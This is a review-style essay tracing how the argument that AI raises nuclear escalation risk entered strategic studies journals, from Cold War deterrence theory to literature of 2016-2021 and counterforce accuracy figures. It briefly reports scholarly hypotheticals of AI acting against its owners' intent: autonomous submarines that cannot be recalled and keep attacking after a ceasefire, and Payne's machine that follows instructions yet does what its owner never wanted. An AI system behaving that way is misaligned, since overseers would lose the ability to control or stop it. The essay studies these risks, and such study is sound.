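# AI and Nuclear Escalation in Strategic Studies Journals: How the Argument Gained Standing and How It Has Aged

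## Deterrence, surprise attack and computers, 1958 to 1991

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of machines for tasks that would take intelligence if people did them. In nuclear matters, it could help armed forces sort the satellite and radar data that would first show an attack, search for an opponent's missiles, or advise the officials who decide whether to fire. Scholars in strategic studies, the academic study of war, deterrence and security policy, began to examine these possibilities seriously in about 2016. Articles in the field's journals warned that AI could expose hidden nuclear forces, shorten the time leaders have to decide, and weaken human control of nuclear weapons. The common worry was escalation, in which a crisis or limited war grows into a nuclear one.

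The reasoning behind those warnings is much older than the technology. American analysts worked it out in the late 1950s, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. They were studying bombers and the first long-range missiles, and their central finding was that two governments that both want peace can still push each other into war if their weapons are easy to destroy.

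### Forces that can strike back

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from attacking by threatening to retaliate. In 1958 most writers on the subject thought that two nuclear-armed powers would deter each other more or less automatically, since a war would ruin both. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued against that belief. *Foreign Affairs*, a policy magazine without peer review, printed the essay in January 1959. Wohlstetter argued that the number of weapons each side had before a war was a poor measure of deterrence, because the attacker would aim at those weapons first. In his view, deterrence depended on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

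The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would be enough to hold off a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate points under very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving the attack would be about one in a million. The attacker also had a cost advantage, since a single intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) costing $16 million might destroy a bomber squadron costing $500 million over five years. Wohlstetter's reasoning was stronger than his forecast of when the threat would arrive. He expected a Soviet force able to attack almost without warning in the early 1960s, but American satellite photographs of 1961 showed only a handful of Soviet ICBMs.

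Wohlstetter listed six hurdles, all of which a retaliatory force has to clear to succeed. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets.

To survive, a nuclear force must withstand what strategists call counterforce, an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Missiles can be protected by concrete or by being hard to find. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) saw that concrete might not remain enough. Once missiles became accurate enough to destroy anything whose position the attacker knew, safety would have to come from mobility and concealment. This idea came to be embodied in mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire missiles and survive by moving and hiding, and in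 ballistic missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by staying undetected.

This led Schelling to an odd position on submarines. He thought the US Navy had to look for ways to detect them, if only to learn how to hide its own, but that Americans should perhaps hope neither side could succeed. A Soviet crew that nobody can find has no reason to fire early, and a Soviet government that trusts its submarines to stay hidden has less reason to fear an American surprise attack.

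Schelling also calculated how much a defender gains from hiding its missiles and from having more of them. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To prevent retaliation, the attacker needs a little over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800, when each target takes three shots. These figures assume, as Schelling noted in a footnote, that the attacker cannot see between salvos which targets it has destroyed. If it can, it could fire 800 missiles at the force of 800, then 400 at the survivors and 200 at what remains, for a total of about 1,400, or roughly 1,000 fewer.

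The third hurdle concerns nuclear command and control (NC3), meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The hidden weapons did worst at this hurdle. Wohlstetter observed that an enemy could jam long-distance messages to submarines and airborne bombers, or destroy the communication centres. A country might keep most of its missiles and still be unable to retaliate, because nobody was left to give the order or no order could get through.

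### The reciprocal fear of attack

Strategic stability exists when no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first. Crisis stability is the part of it that depends on incentives to attack early during a crisis, when each side already suspects the other. Wohlstetter compared the unstable case to a gun duel in a Western. If whoever shoots first survives, waiting is extremely risky, whatever either man would have preferred. Schelling gave the survivor's excuse as "He was about to kill me in self-defense." If both men were sure they would live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing early.

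In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), the RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg gave a formula for how likely an enemy attack would have to seem before striking first looked better than waiting. He called that probability the critical risk.

A simple version, with invented numbers, works as follows. Let continued peace cost a state 0, striking first cost it A (mainly the damage from whatever retaliation follows), and being struck first cost it B. Call its estimate of the chance of being attacked q. If it waits, it expects to lose q × B. If it strikes, it loses A for certain. Striking looks better when

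q × B > A, or q > A/B.

Let B be 100. If the opponent's forces are well hidden, retaliation will be terrible and A might be 90. The threshold is then 0.9, so even on this cold calculation leaders would have to be 90 percent sure of an incoming attack before a first strike made sense. If the opponent's launchers become easy to find, a first strike would destroy most of them, retaliation would shrink, and A might fall to 30. The threshold then drops to 0.3. Leaders could now have a reason to strike first even if they thought an attack unlikely, although neither government has become more aggressive.

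Vulnerability at home raises B. A state whose own missiles are exposed loses more if it is struck first, because it also loses its means of fighting back and bargaining. If B rises to 150 while A stays at 90, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

Ellsberg applied his version to a proposal then under consideration to station unprotected, slow-to-fire American missiles in Europe. The missiles would add almost nothing to retaliation, because a Soviet first strike would destroy them, but they would do great harm if the United States fired first. They would therefore make it more dangerous for the Soviet Union to wait too long, lower its threshold for striking first, and give it better grounds for expecting an American attack. Wohlstetter had already made much the same criticism of the Thor and Jupiter missiles then on their way to European bases.

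The opponent makes the same calculation as the side estimating q, and its fear depends partly on how frightened it thinks its rival is. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears would multiply between two rational players, each worrying about what the other worries about. In the book version, he concludes that these layers of worry add nothing if both sides know the basic risk that the other will attack without good reason. Either that risk is high enough to make one side strike, in which case both do, or it is too low and both hold back.

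Schelling's analysis produced a spiral only when he added a warning system that makes mistakes. Such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. For a given level of spending, reducing the risk of one error raises the risk of the other. A government that grows more afraid of surprise will accept weaker evidence of attack, which makes it more likely to "retaliate" against a seagull. Its opponent, seeing this, has good reason to relax its own standard of evidence. Although each adjustment is sensible on its own, together they leave both sides in more danger than before. In the symmetrical case, where surprise attack is worth less to each side than peace, Schelling found that both would do better to agree to have no warning system at all.

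A crisis changes the meaning of an alarm, as another set of invented figures shows. In this example, a system detects 99 of every 100 real attacks and has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on any given day. On a quiet day, when leaders put the chance of attack at 1 in 1,000, an alarm should raise their estimate to about 9 per cent. In a crisis, when they already put it at 5 per cent, the same alarm should raise it to about 84 per cent, which is still below a threshold of 0.9 but far above one of 0.3. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality shows nothing, the estimate should fall back to 5 per cent. But leaders who expect to lose their missiles within minutes may feel they have no time to check a second sensor.

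In real decisions, losses on such a scale cannot be measured in units, and no leader is known to have worked out a ratio beforehand. Ellsberg thought of his scheme as "a machine for asking useful questions". Analysts can use it to ask whether any new technology changes A, B or q, and for which side.

### False alarms, and a machine for retaliation

The US Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure of the 1950s let it act on a warning without committing to an attack. Bombers took off on a serious but uncertain warning and turned back unless they received a definite order to go on. A radio failure would therefore keep a few bombers out of a real war rather than start one by mistake. Wohlstetter pointed out that nobody could reliably recall a missile after launch, and he expected governments to wait for much clearer evidence before firing one.

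Fear of a counterforce strike creates pressure to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after an attack is detected but before it lands. This lets a state use vulnerable missiles before they are destroyed, but it makes an irreversible decision depend on sensors and a few minutes of judgment. An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner.

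On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system produced the kind of error that Schelling had described. Relations were very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a satellite warning centre south of Moscow when its computer showed one American missile launch and then four more, and rated the information as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he thought the United States was unlikely to begin a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted a system that had only recently entered service, and that ground radar had confirmed nothing. Investigators traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

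Petrov has since become the standard case against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. It is a good case, but a limited one. He could not launch anything himself; his job was to pass a judgment to his superiors, who might also have doubted the alarm. Nobody can say how close the night came to war. The episode does show that Petrov used knowledge the computer lacked, since he compared its count of launches with what he would expect an American attack to look like.

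Besides false alarms, an unwanted war can start through inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate acts affect the opponent in ways that were not intended or foreseen. Schelling imagined American aircraft in a limited war flying from North Africa or the Mediterranean towards targets near the Soviet border, on a course that Soviet officers could take for the start of an all-out attack. He also quoted the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on how both sides could make this mistake at once. In Gromyko's scenario, meteors or interference appear on radar screens, each side sends up its bombers as a precaution, the two fleets notice each other over the Arctic, and both sides conclude that the attack is real. Schelling thought that each government would then have to prove within hours, not just say, that its forces were standing down, and that it could do so only with arrangements made well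 beforehand.

The third of Wohlstetter's hurdles troubled Soviet leaders more, because they feared a "decapitation" strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. Their engineers built a system called Perimeter to make sure that an order would still go out. How it worked is in dispute. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018) follows a 2009 history by the journalist David Hoffman, in which the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", that would have launched the surviving ICBMs after a first strike if it could not contact the political leadership. The Soviet Union reportedly rejected this in favour of a system that would automatically hand launch authority to commanders in the field but always keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person had to take part in the decision before the system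 acted. Other accounts treat the two names as one system and say it could fire by itself once someone had switched it on. Russian media have reported that Perimeter still exists and uses some kind of AI, but this does little to settle the dispute, since "AI" can mean anything from a short list of programmed rules to a trained neural network.

Even the milder version could make a crisis safer or more dangerous. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow his death can wait out a doubtful alarm, which raises crisis stability. But Geist and Lohn note that a mechanism for large automatic retaliation suits the response to an attack out of the blue and could be disastrous in a crisis, when forces are moving and signals are easy to misread. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system cannot have deterred the United States.

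### Artificial intelligence in the nuclear debate of the 1980s

AI research and nuclear strategy were connected from the start. Geist and Lohn recall that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in a 1950 article on computer chess that similar methods might soon produce machines for making simple military decisions, and that the US Air Force supported some of the first working AI programs. A decade later the strategist Herman Kahn described "doomsday machines", computers programmed to recognise an unacceptable provocation and retaliate, as an example of how not to run a deterrent.

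The subject became practical in 1983, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, began its Strategic Computing programme. DARPA promised a new generation of machine intelligence that could adapt to unexpected enemy behaviour in the field. Some computer scientists objected. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a collection of pieces from 1985 to 1987, Jacky described the strain on the profession when the generous sponsor of its general research began to want weapons, and recorded the extravagant predictions people were making about AI at the time.

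Scholars of arms control noticed as well. In 1986 Allan Din wrote a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) under the title "Strategic Computing: New Risks and Vulnerabilities", and the next year he edited a whole volume on AI, weapons and arms control. SIPRI presented it as the first attempt at a broad overview of machine intelligence in international security. Its starting point was that computers were changing military decision-making less visibly than other inventions were changing weapons, and that their importance had grown steadily since the beginning of the decade. Contributors from six countries wrote on the automated battlefield and on the software that President Reagan's planned missile defence would need. What may surprise a later reader is how much room the book gave to AI as a help. A third of its twelve chapters dealt with arms control analysis,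 among them one on computers for monitoring and verification and one, by Din himself, on an expert system for nuclear arms control. (An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists.)

Another contributor, Paul Davis of RAND, wrote on simulating nuclear strategy. His longer report two years later, *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), is the fullest argument of the period about how a first strike might happen. Davis used the AI methods of the day to represent leaders' reasoning. He first wrote short, plausible stories that ended in a first strike, then compared them with what psychologists knew about errors of judgment, and arranged the results in a branching diagram of the ways a leader might decide to strike.

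Most of the routes involved desperation and fatalism, and few involved calculation. Davis reduced them to a small set of "dangerous ideas": that total war is inevitable and imminent, that the enemy is almost certain to strike first if we do not, and that striking second would be far worse than striking first. In the terms of the earlier example, a leader who holds the first two ideas sets q too high, and one who holds the third believes that A is far below B. Davis thought strategists paid too much attention to the vulnerability of weapons and too little to fear, stereotypes of the enemy and the habit of ignoring news that contradicts existing beliefs. But he granted that vulnerable forces can make a dangerous idea true.

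Davis's warning about command and control has held up well. He argued that plans to destroy an enemy's leadership and communications work best in a first strike, because hitting those targets after absorbing an attack is much harder. Officers who regard such plans as a requirement may decide in a crisis that they must strike first. His remedies included sturdier command systems and a standing reminder that national survival would be lost either way, which amounts to telling leaders that A is nearly as large as B. He also hoped that modellers could identify many of the dangerous ideas beforehand and design displays of information to counter them as they arose, an early argument for using AI to restrain escalation. Davis acknowledged that nobody could test such models against real nuclear decisions, so they could lay out lines of reasoning but not show how often leaders would follow them.

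The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, an American research project of the late 1980s, applied AI to planning nuclear attacks. Its targets were the Soviet Union's mobile ICBM launchers, which relied on movement to survive. As Geist and Lohn describe it, expert systems would have turned reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans, and B-2 bomber crews would have carried them out. The computers would not have controlled any weapon, but the project still threatened stability because the system, combined with the other sensors and weapons that planners had in mind, would have severely challenged the survival of the Soviet arsenal. The AI of the time was not capable enough for this. Expert systems could apply rules to a launcher's reported position, but finding the launcher in a mass of images required machine vision, which made large advances only with the neural networks of the 2010s.

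## How AI and nuclear risk entered the journals, 2016 to 2021

Neural networks improved quickly in the 2010s, both at recognising objects in images and at other tasks, such as playing games. In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's research company DeepMind, beat the best human players of Go, a board game with too many possible positions for a computer to search exhaustively. The US Defense Department had already begun its Third Offset strategy in late 2014, which aimed to keep the United States ahead of China and Russia through new technology. The first two offsets had used nuclear weapons and, from the 1970s, information technology to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, put AI and autonomy at the core of the third.

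Strategic studies was slower to take up AI. Kenneth Payne, who taught at King's College London, had written a good part of the field's literature on the subject, and two years after AlphaGo's first major victory he still called that literature "sparse" in *Artificial Intelligence* (Payne 2018).

### Strategy, sensors and robots

In 2016 the peer-reviewed *Journal of Strategic Studies* published "Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", by Kareem Ayoub and Payne. *Charting AI IR*, a 2024 survey by Baele and Bukhari of research on AI and international relations, quotes the article's central claim, that AI would have "a profound impact on the conduct of strategy" and upset the balance of power. The article was about strategy in general and was partly hopeful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites it among works suggesting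 that AI might be less prone than people to the errors and emotions that lead governments into war.

Nuclear weapons became a prominent topic in 2017. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *International Security*, also peer reviewed, that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. AI was only a small part of their argument. That autumn, Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer wrote about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, in *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. They warned of an arms race and of escalation too fast for people to stop.

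Leys (2018), then a law student, complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that scholars had hardly considered how autonomous weapons would affect a confrontation between major powers. The article appeared in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a US Air Force journal, and consisted mainly of five invented crises modelled on real ones.

In one of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet, and Moscow blames its targeting software. Nobody can check the excuse, but an American government reluctant to fight for its ally may find it useful. In another, a robotic American aircraft rams a Chinese drone over the South China Sea to protect a piloted fighter. Because no pilot dies, neither public demands revenge, but both governments also feel free to send more patrols. Leys concluded that autonomous weapons might make such crises more likely but less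 dangerous.

His other cases were darker. In one, Congress replaces American soldiers in Korea with robots, and South Koreans begin to doubt American protection. Schelling had argued that a small garrison deters attack because the deaths of its soldiers would oblige their government to fight, and the destruction of robots would not create that obligation. In the last case, a war destroys the satellites that link American commanders to their autonomous submarines. After a ceasefire, one of the submarines sinks a Chinese cruiser, and Washington has to admit that it cannot call the others off.

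Leys offered these as possible mechanisms and did not estimate how likely they were. He mentions nuclear weapons only in passing, for instance as something a worried South Korea might build. But his reasoning comes directly from nuclear deterrence theory, and his conclusions are not always unfavorable to the machines.

Payne's own article of 2018, also in *Survival*, was the most ambitious of the group. He concluded that AI might change strategy more than nuclear weapons had. Nuclear weapons increased destructive power but left the decision to use them to people, who could be frightened, proud or tired. AI could take over some of the judgments about risk, resolve and escalation, and would make them differently.

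Payne expected AI to favour the attacker, whereas nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike favour the defender, since nobody gains by attacking. When machines fight at great speed, he argued, moving first might be enough to win. People also fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new, which normally helps the defender, but Payne thought a machine would have no such attachment. His main nuclear example was a swarm of underwater robots that wait in narrow sea passages and detect submarines by tiny distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. He wrote that AI would improve the odds of a successful first strike against a small nuclear arsenal, and perhaps even against a larger one.

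The example of underwater robots included no numbers, and the argument from psychology assumes that AI will lack human biases. Rendall and his co-authors repeat a later warning from James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, that systems trained partly on human data will absorb its biases. Payne's point about measurement is stronger. A slightly better algorithm might decide a war, yet no government could know beforehand whose algorithm was better. Two rivals could therefore both expect to win and take risks that one of them would have avoided if it had known whose was better.

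Payne also doubted that removing human emotion from strategy would make it safer. In his reading, leaders in the Cuban missile crisis improvised while confused and afraid, and often learned what they wanted only as events unfolded. A machine instructed in advance to protect its country's credibility might keep escalating after those leaders had changed their minds.

These writers did not yet form a school. Payne cites neither Lieber and Press nor Altmann and Sauer, although Altmann and Sauer had published in the same journal a year earlier, and Leys cites neither of the two 2017 articles. A more connected literature grew up around Michael Horowitz and Johnson. Horowitz, a political scientist who had studied how military inventions spread, published on AI and the balance of power in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2018. In the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2019, he argued that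 the fear of losing a war fought at machine speed could itself be destabilising. Johnson, whose warning Rendall and his co-authors repeat, began a long series of articles in 2019 that, unlike the earlier work, made both AI and nuclear weapons central to the argument. He wrote about drone swarms, rivalry between the United States and China, and the delegation of nuclear decisions to machines, and in 2021 he published a book on AI and strategic stability.

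### Reports from RAND and SIPRI

Some of the most detailed work of these years was published outside the journals. Geist, a historian of Russia, and Lohn, an engineer, wrote their 2018 paper for RAND after three workshops in May and June 2017. The workshops had 16, 19 and 15 participants, including nuclear specialists, AI researchers and officials from the Pentagon and the State Department. They looked ahead to 2040.

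Participants in the first workshop imagined four futures, in which Russia gained a clear nuclear lead, China caught up with the United States and Russia, Pakistan drove back an Indian invasion with small nuclear weapons, or a collapsing North Korea attacked its neighbours. They then asked which uses of AI each state would want. At the second workshop, in San Francisco, members of the two professions disagreed about whether AI could track an opponent's missile launchers. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce convincing fakes while a second learns to detect them. This group thought that the side hiding its launchers would be able to fool the tracking software.

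Geist and Lohn worked through two cases. In the first, one state uses AI to hunt another's mobile launchers. According to an unpublished RAND model, this would be hard even for an attacker who knows exactly where a launcher is, because the launcher can drive away while the missile is in the air. With a flight time of ten minutes, the attacker would need three of the largest American submarine warheads (475 kilotons each) or five of the 100-kiloton type to cover the area that one launcher could reach. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would be enough, and even conventional weapons might be enough if they could arrive within a few minutes.

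The attacker would therefore need both better software and forces near the border, where the other side could see them. The chance to destroy the launchers would last only minutes, which would tempt the attacker to seize it and the defender to fire first. Geist and Lohn concluded from this that states could agree to keep such weapons beyond a certain distance and could verify compliance.

Their larger conclusion was that AI could be destabilising because "it works just well enough to feed uncertainty". A government cannot test its rival's software, so it may take precautions against a capability the rival does not have. As evidence, they cited a debate in the Russian military press about the vulnerability of Russia's forces, and Russia's return to large missiles in fixed silos, which it would probably have to launch while an attack was still under way. This evidence makes the fear plausible,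 though AI was only one of several American capabilities that worried Moscow.

The second case was an AI adviser with no control over any weapon. If a program outplayed people in parts of military war games, commanders would probably begin to trust it as much as their human staff. Geist and Lohn saw two reasons for caution. First, the program would have no data from a real nuclear exchange to learn from, although human advisers have none either. Second, unlike a navigation app, it would face an opponent working to deceive it. The opponent might corrupt its training data or discover a pattern of launches that it would mistake for harmless.

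A reliable AI adviser could also prevent mistakes. One optimistic proposal was that a state share the algorithm with its adversary, so that both would know which actions would cause escalation. Geist and Lohn recognised that the adversary could then go just short of those actions. Participants agreed that the most dangerous time would come just after AI first provided a new capability, before anyone understood how it failed.

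The other large project came from SIPRI, more than thirty years after its 1987 volume. It produced three collections of essays, on the Euro-Atlantic region (May 2019), East Asia (October 2019) and South Asia (April 2020), and then a final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020). In it, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues criticised earlier work as mostly Western in outlook and abstract in approach. They held workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York, and examined the AI plans of eight nuclear-armed states, leaving out Israel because it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

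They expected the effects of AI to differ from region to region. If a dominant power used AI to strengthen its nuclear forces, a weaker rival might lose confidence in its ability to retaliate. If the weaker state gained instead, AI could restore a balance. Like Geist and Lohn, they thought that a rival's investment in AI could cause alarm before it produced any weapons, and that a frightened government might respond by raising its alert level or automating its launch procedures. They were more guarded about the outcome than most of the journal authors, since governments had published little on AI in their nuclear forces. They expected adoption to be slow and found it hard to imagine AI alone causing the use of nuclear weapons.

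These were the main publications by 2021. The two institutional journals serve officials and officers as well as scholars, so their editors must also judge whether a paper is useful for policy.

| Year | Authors and venue | Kind of review | Main claim | Place of AI and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Ayoub and Payne, *Journal of Strategic Studies* | Peer reviewed | AI will change how states make strategy and upset the balance of power | AI central, nuclear weapons marginal |
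| 2017 | Lieber and Press, *International Security* | Peer reviewed | Sensors and accuracy are exposing nuclear forces | AI marginal, nuclear weapons central |
| 2017 | Altmann and Sauer, *Survival* | Institute's journal | Autonomous weapons could cause arms races and rapid escalation | AI central, nuclear weapons one concern among several |
| 2018 | Leys, *Strategic Studies Quarterly* | US Air Force journal | Autonomous weapons could calm some crises and worsen others | AI central, nuclear weapons in passing |
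| 2018 | Geist and Lohn, RAND | Institute's report | AI could weaken deterrence by 2040, even if rivals overrate it | Both central |
| 2018 | Payne, *Survival* | Institute's journal | AI favours attack and takes human psychology out of strategy | AI central, nuclear weapons mainly a comparison |
| 2019 | Horowitz, *Journal of Strategic Studies* | Peer reviewed | Fear of losing at machine speed is destabilising | AI central, nuclear weapons secondary |
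| 2019–2020 | Boulanin and colleagues and three collections, SIPRI | Institute's reports; one outside reviewer for the last | Effects on stability differ by region | Both central |
| 2019–2021 | Johnson, several journals | Mostly peer reviewed | AI worsens existing paths to nuclear escalation | Both central |

### In what sense these warnings came first

Scholars were writing about the risks and effects of AI well before 2016, so people who describe the nuclear argument as the first AI risk that serious scholars accepted are wrong if they mean it broadly. Din's contributors linked AI with nuclear danger in the 1980s. Baele and Bukhari date the earliest attempts to consider AI's effect on international relations as a whole to the early 1990s, citing a 1991 work by Valerie Hudson. By 2010, philosophers were writing in their own journals about machines more intelligent than people.

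Lawyers and ethicists also took up military AI early. In 2011 the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review* published an article on governing military robots. The next year Peter Asaro set out the human rights case against autonomous weapons in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, and Human Rights Watch called for a ban. States were soon discussing these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Boulanin and colleagues, those talks shaped much of the later writing on military AI, which dealt with the dangers to people in war and gave little attention to relations between nuclear powers.

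A claim to have been first is defensible only within strategic studies, and only for the period since neural networks began to improve rapidly. Even then, the answer depends on the question. Ayoub and Payne were probably the first to treat modern AI as a subject for strategy in a leading journal of the field. Lieber and Press were ahead of the others on the vulnerability of nuclear forces, if an argument mainly about sensors counts. Altmann and Sauer have the best claim to the first article in such a journal to focus on both AI and strategic stability. Boulanin and colleagues say that growing numbers of nuclear scholars turned to AI from 2017, which suggests when the field as a whole began to take the subject seriously. Their list of six notable early studies does not include Ayoub and Payne's.

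### Old concepts with a new cause

In *AI Technologies and International Relations* (2024), Bode examined whether scholars had needed new ideas to study AI. She found that those in strategic studies mostly had not. They kept their existing concepts and added AI to the analysis.

The claim that AI will find hidden missiles concerns counterforce and second-strike capability. In terms of Ellsberg's critical risk, this ability would lower A, the loss from striking first, for the side with the better sensors. It would also raise the other side's q, its estimate of the chance of being attacked. Geist and Lohn's point about overrated software fits too, because q is an estimate and an imaginary capability can raise it as easily as a real one.

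Fast autonomous weapons are a new route to inadvertent escalation. When two sets of machines react to each other before anyone can intervene, the result resembles Gromyko's story of the two bomber fleets over the Arctic. Leys compared this to the stock market, where trading programs have driven prices down by responding to one another's sales. An AI adviser that misreads an attack, or reports one that isn't happening, repeats Schelling's problem of the seagull and the aeroplane. The submarines that nobody could recall are an example of Wohlstetter's third hurdle, the passing of orders. They also illustrate Schelling's point that a threat works only if the other side believes that complying will end it.

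Payne's worry about unmeasurable algorithms has a precedent, which he mentions, in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead. The political scientist James Fearon turned the general idea into a theory in 1995, arguing that states may fight because they disagree about who would win. The supposed AI arms race is a case of what Robert Jervis called the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Burton asks in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines* whether anyone could sensibly study AI without that concept.

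This inheritance let readers who doubted every claim about AI still check the second half of the argument, from exposed launchers or less time for decisions to a greater risk of war, because the field had debated those steps for sixty years. But it also meant that an article could be careless about computers and still be sound on deterrence. Bode notes that strategic scholars tend to treat technology either as a neutral tool or as a force with its own direction, to which states can only adapt. Neither view gives scholars much reason to study the companies, engineers and procurement offices that decide what a system will do. Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen, writing in the same forum as Baele and Bukhari, thought that institutions would shape the effects of AI more than the technology would, and criticised colleagues for simple stories in which AI made everything bigger,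 faster and smarter.

One of Payne's concerns was harder to translate into deterrence theory, which assumes that a weapon either does what its owner orders or breaks down. He worried about a machine that carries out its instructions perfectly and still does something its owner would never have wanted. He called this the principal–agent problem, a term from economics for the problem that arises whenever one party acts on behalf of another. This part of his article had the least to do with nuclear weapons and was the furthest from the work of Wohlstetter and Schelling.

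### Why the journals accepted the argument

The explanations that follow are inferences from who published what, where and when, made without testimony from editors or referees. Referees' reports are normally confidential, and a rejected manuscript leaves no public trace.

The writers' reputations must have helped. Lieber and Press had been writing about nuclear counterforce in *International Security* for a decade, Horowitz had written a well-known book on military innovation, and Payne had written three books on strategy and psychology. Writers with that experience know what a journal in their field expects. Leys is the obvious counterexample, since he was still studying law when *Strategic Studies Quarterly* accepted his article, though he made much the same kind of argument as they did.

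Leys's case fits better with official interest. Both he and Payne began with the Third Offset strategy, and Leys told his readers that it could not succeed without research like his. It is not surprising that the editors of an Air Force journal wanted articles about autonomous aircraft. Other governments were also making plans for AI, and at least 17 countries published an AI strategy or announced a major AI policy between 2017 and early 2018. In November 2015, Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, a plan for Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with an enormous nuclear warhead. Russian press reports said that AI would steer it past American defences. Geist and Lohn opened their paper with this episode.

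All this explains the timing well but the content less well, because a defence ministry seeking an advantage has no obvious reason to welcome being told that the advantage may frighten an opponent into striking first.

Money seems to have mattered more for the reports than for the articles. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, paid for SIPRI's two-year project, and the workshops in Beijing and Colombo would probably not have happened without it. RAND used donations and its own income. Payne and Leys name no grant. Funding probably made the literature larger and less Western, but there is little sign that it helped the subject get into the journals.

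Finally, the argument rested on modest assumptions about AI. Payne regarded artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, as a distant prospect. Boulanin and colleagues considered only narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside because they saw it as having little relevance to nuclear strategy. Looking back in 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that scholars of international relations had concentrated "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI. A sceptical referee could therefore accept such an article without taking a position on whether machines would one day outthink people.

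The nuclear articles combined a theory that scholars in the field already trusted with a forecast they did not find extravagant, and this combination explains the pattern better than either feature alone. Legal and ethical critics of autonomous weapons also made modest assumptions and wrote about narrow AI earlier, yet they published mainly in journals of law and ethics. The idea of a race towards superintelligence rested on a familiar theory, since a race in which each state fears that another will get there first is a straightforward security dilemma. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, discussed such a race in a widely read book of 2014, but strategic journals published little about it for years.

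Three bodies of writing are a small sample, and some of the pattern exists because journals cover different subjects. An editor at *International Security* who received a good paper on the rights of civilians facing armed robots might well have suggested the *Journal of Military Ethics* instead.

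## Since 2017: whether AI can find hidden nuclear forces

The warning that AI could expose hidden nuclear forces is easier to check than the other two because much of it rests on counts of launchers, satellites, warheads and minutes. It grew out of two articles that hardly mention AI. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) used declassified documents and naval histories to argue that the United States had been much better at finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most scholars believed. Lieber and Press (2017) then modelled what newer weapons and sensors could do.

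Lieber and Press argued that weapons had become accurate enough to destroy targets hardened with concrete and steel, and that better sensors were making nuclear forces harder to hide. Arsenal size also gave less protection, because world stockpiles had shrunk by about 80 per cent since the end of the Cold War.

### Accurate missiles and hardened silos

Concrete protects a missile from a near miss but not from a direct hit. Lieber and Press calculated that a warhead from an American submarine in 1985 had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a silo that could withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch. By 2017 the chance had risen to 80 per cent, and for a land-based missile it had risen from 54 to 74 per cent. Their summary of the article, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), gives about 90 per cent for the submarine warhead, which fits the more reliable missiles they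 assume in part of the article.

For decades an attacker could not make up for poor accuracy by sending more warheads, because the warheads would have destroyed each other. An explosion can wreck any warhead that follows within three to five seconds. After six to eight seconds, the dust forms a cloud that can destroy incoming warheads and takes about 20 minutes to settle. The gap between these two dangers left time for two warheads per silo, but not for three or four. Better accuracy eased the problem by almost eliminating warheads that arrive but miss, leaving a cloud over an undamaged silo. A missile that breaks down on the way raises no dust, so it does not block later warheads.

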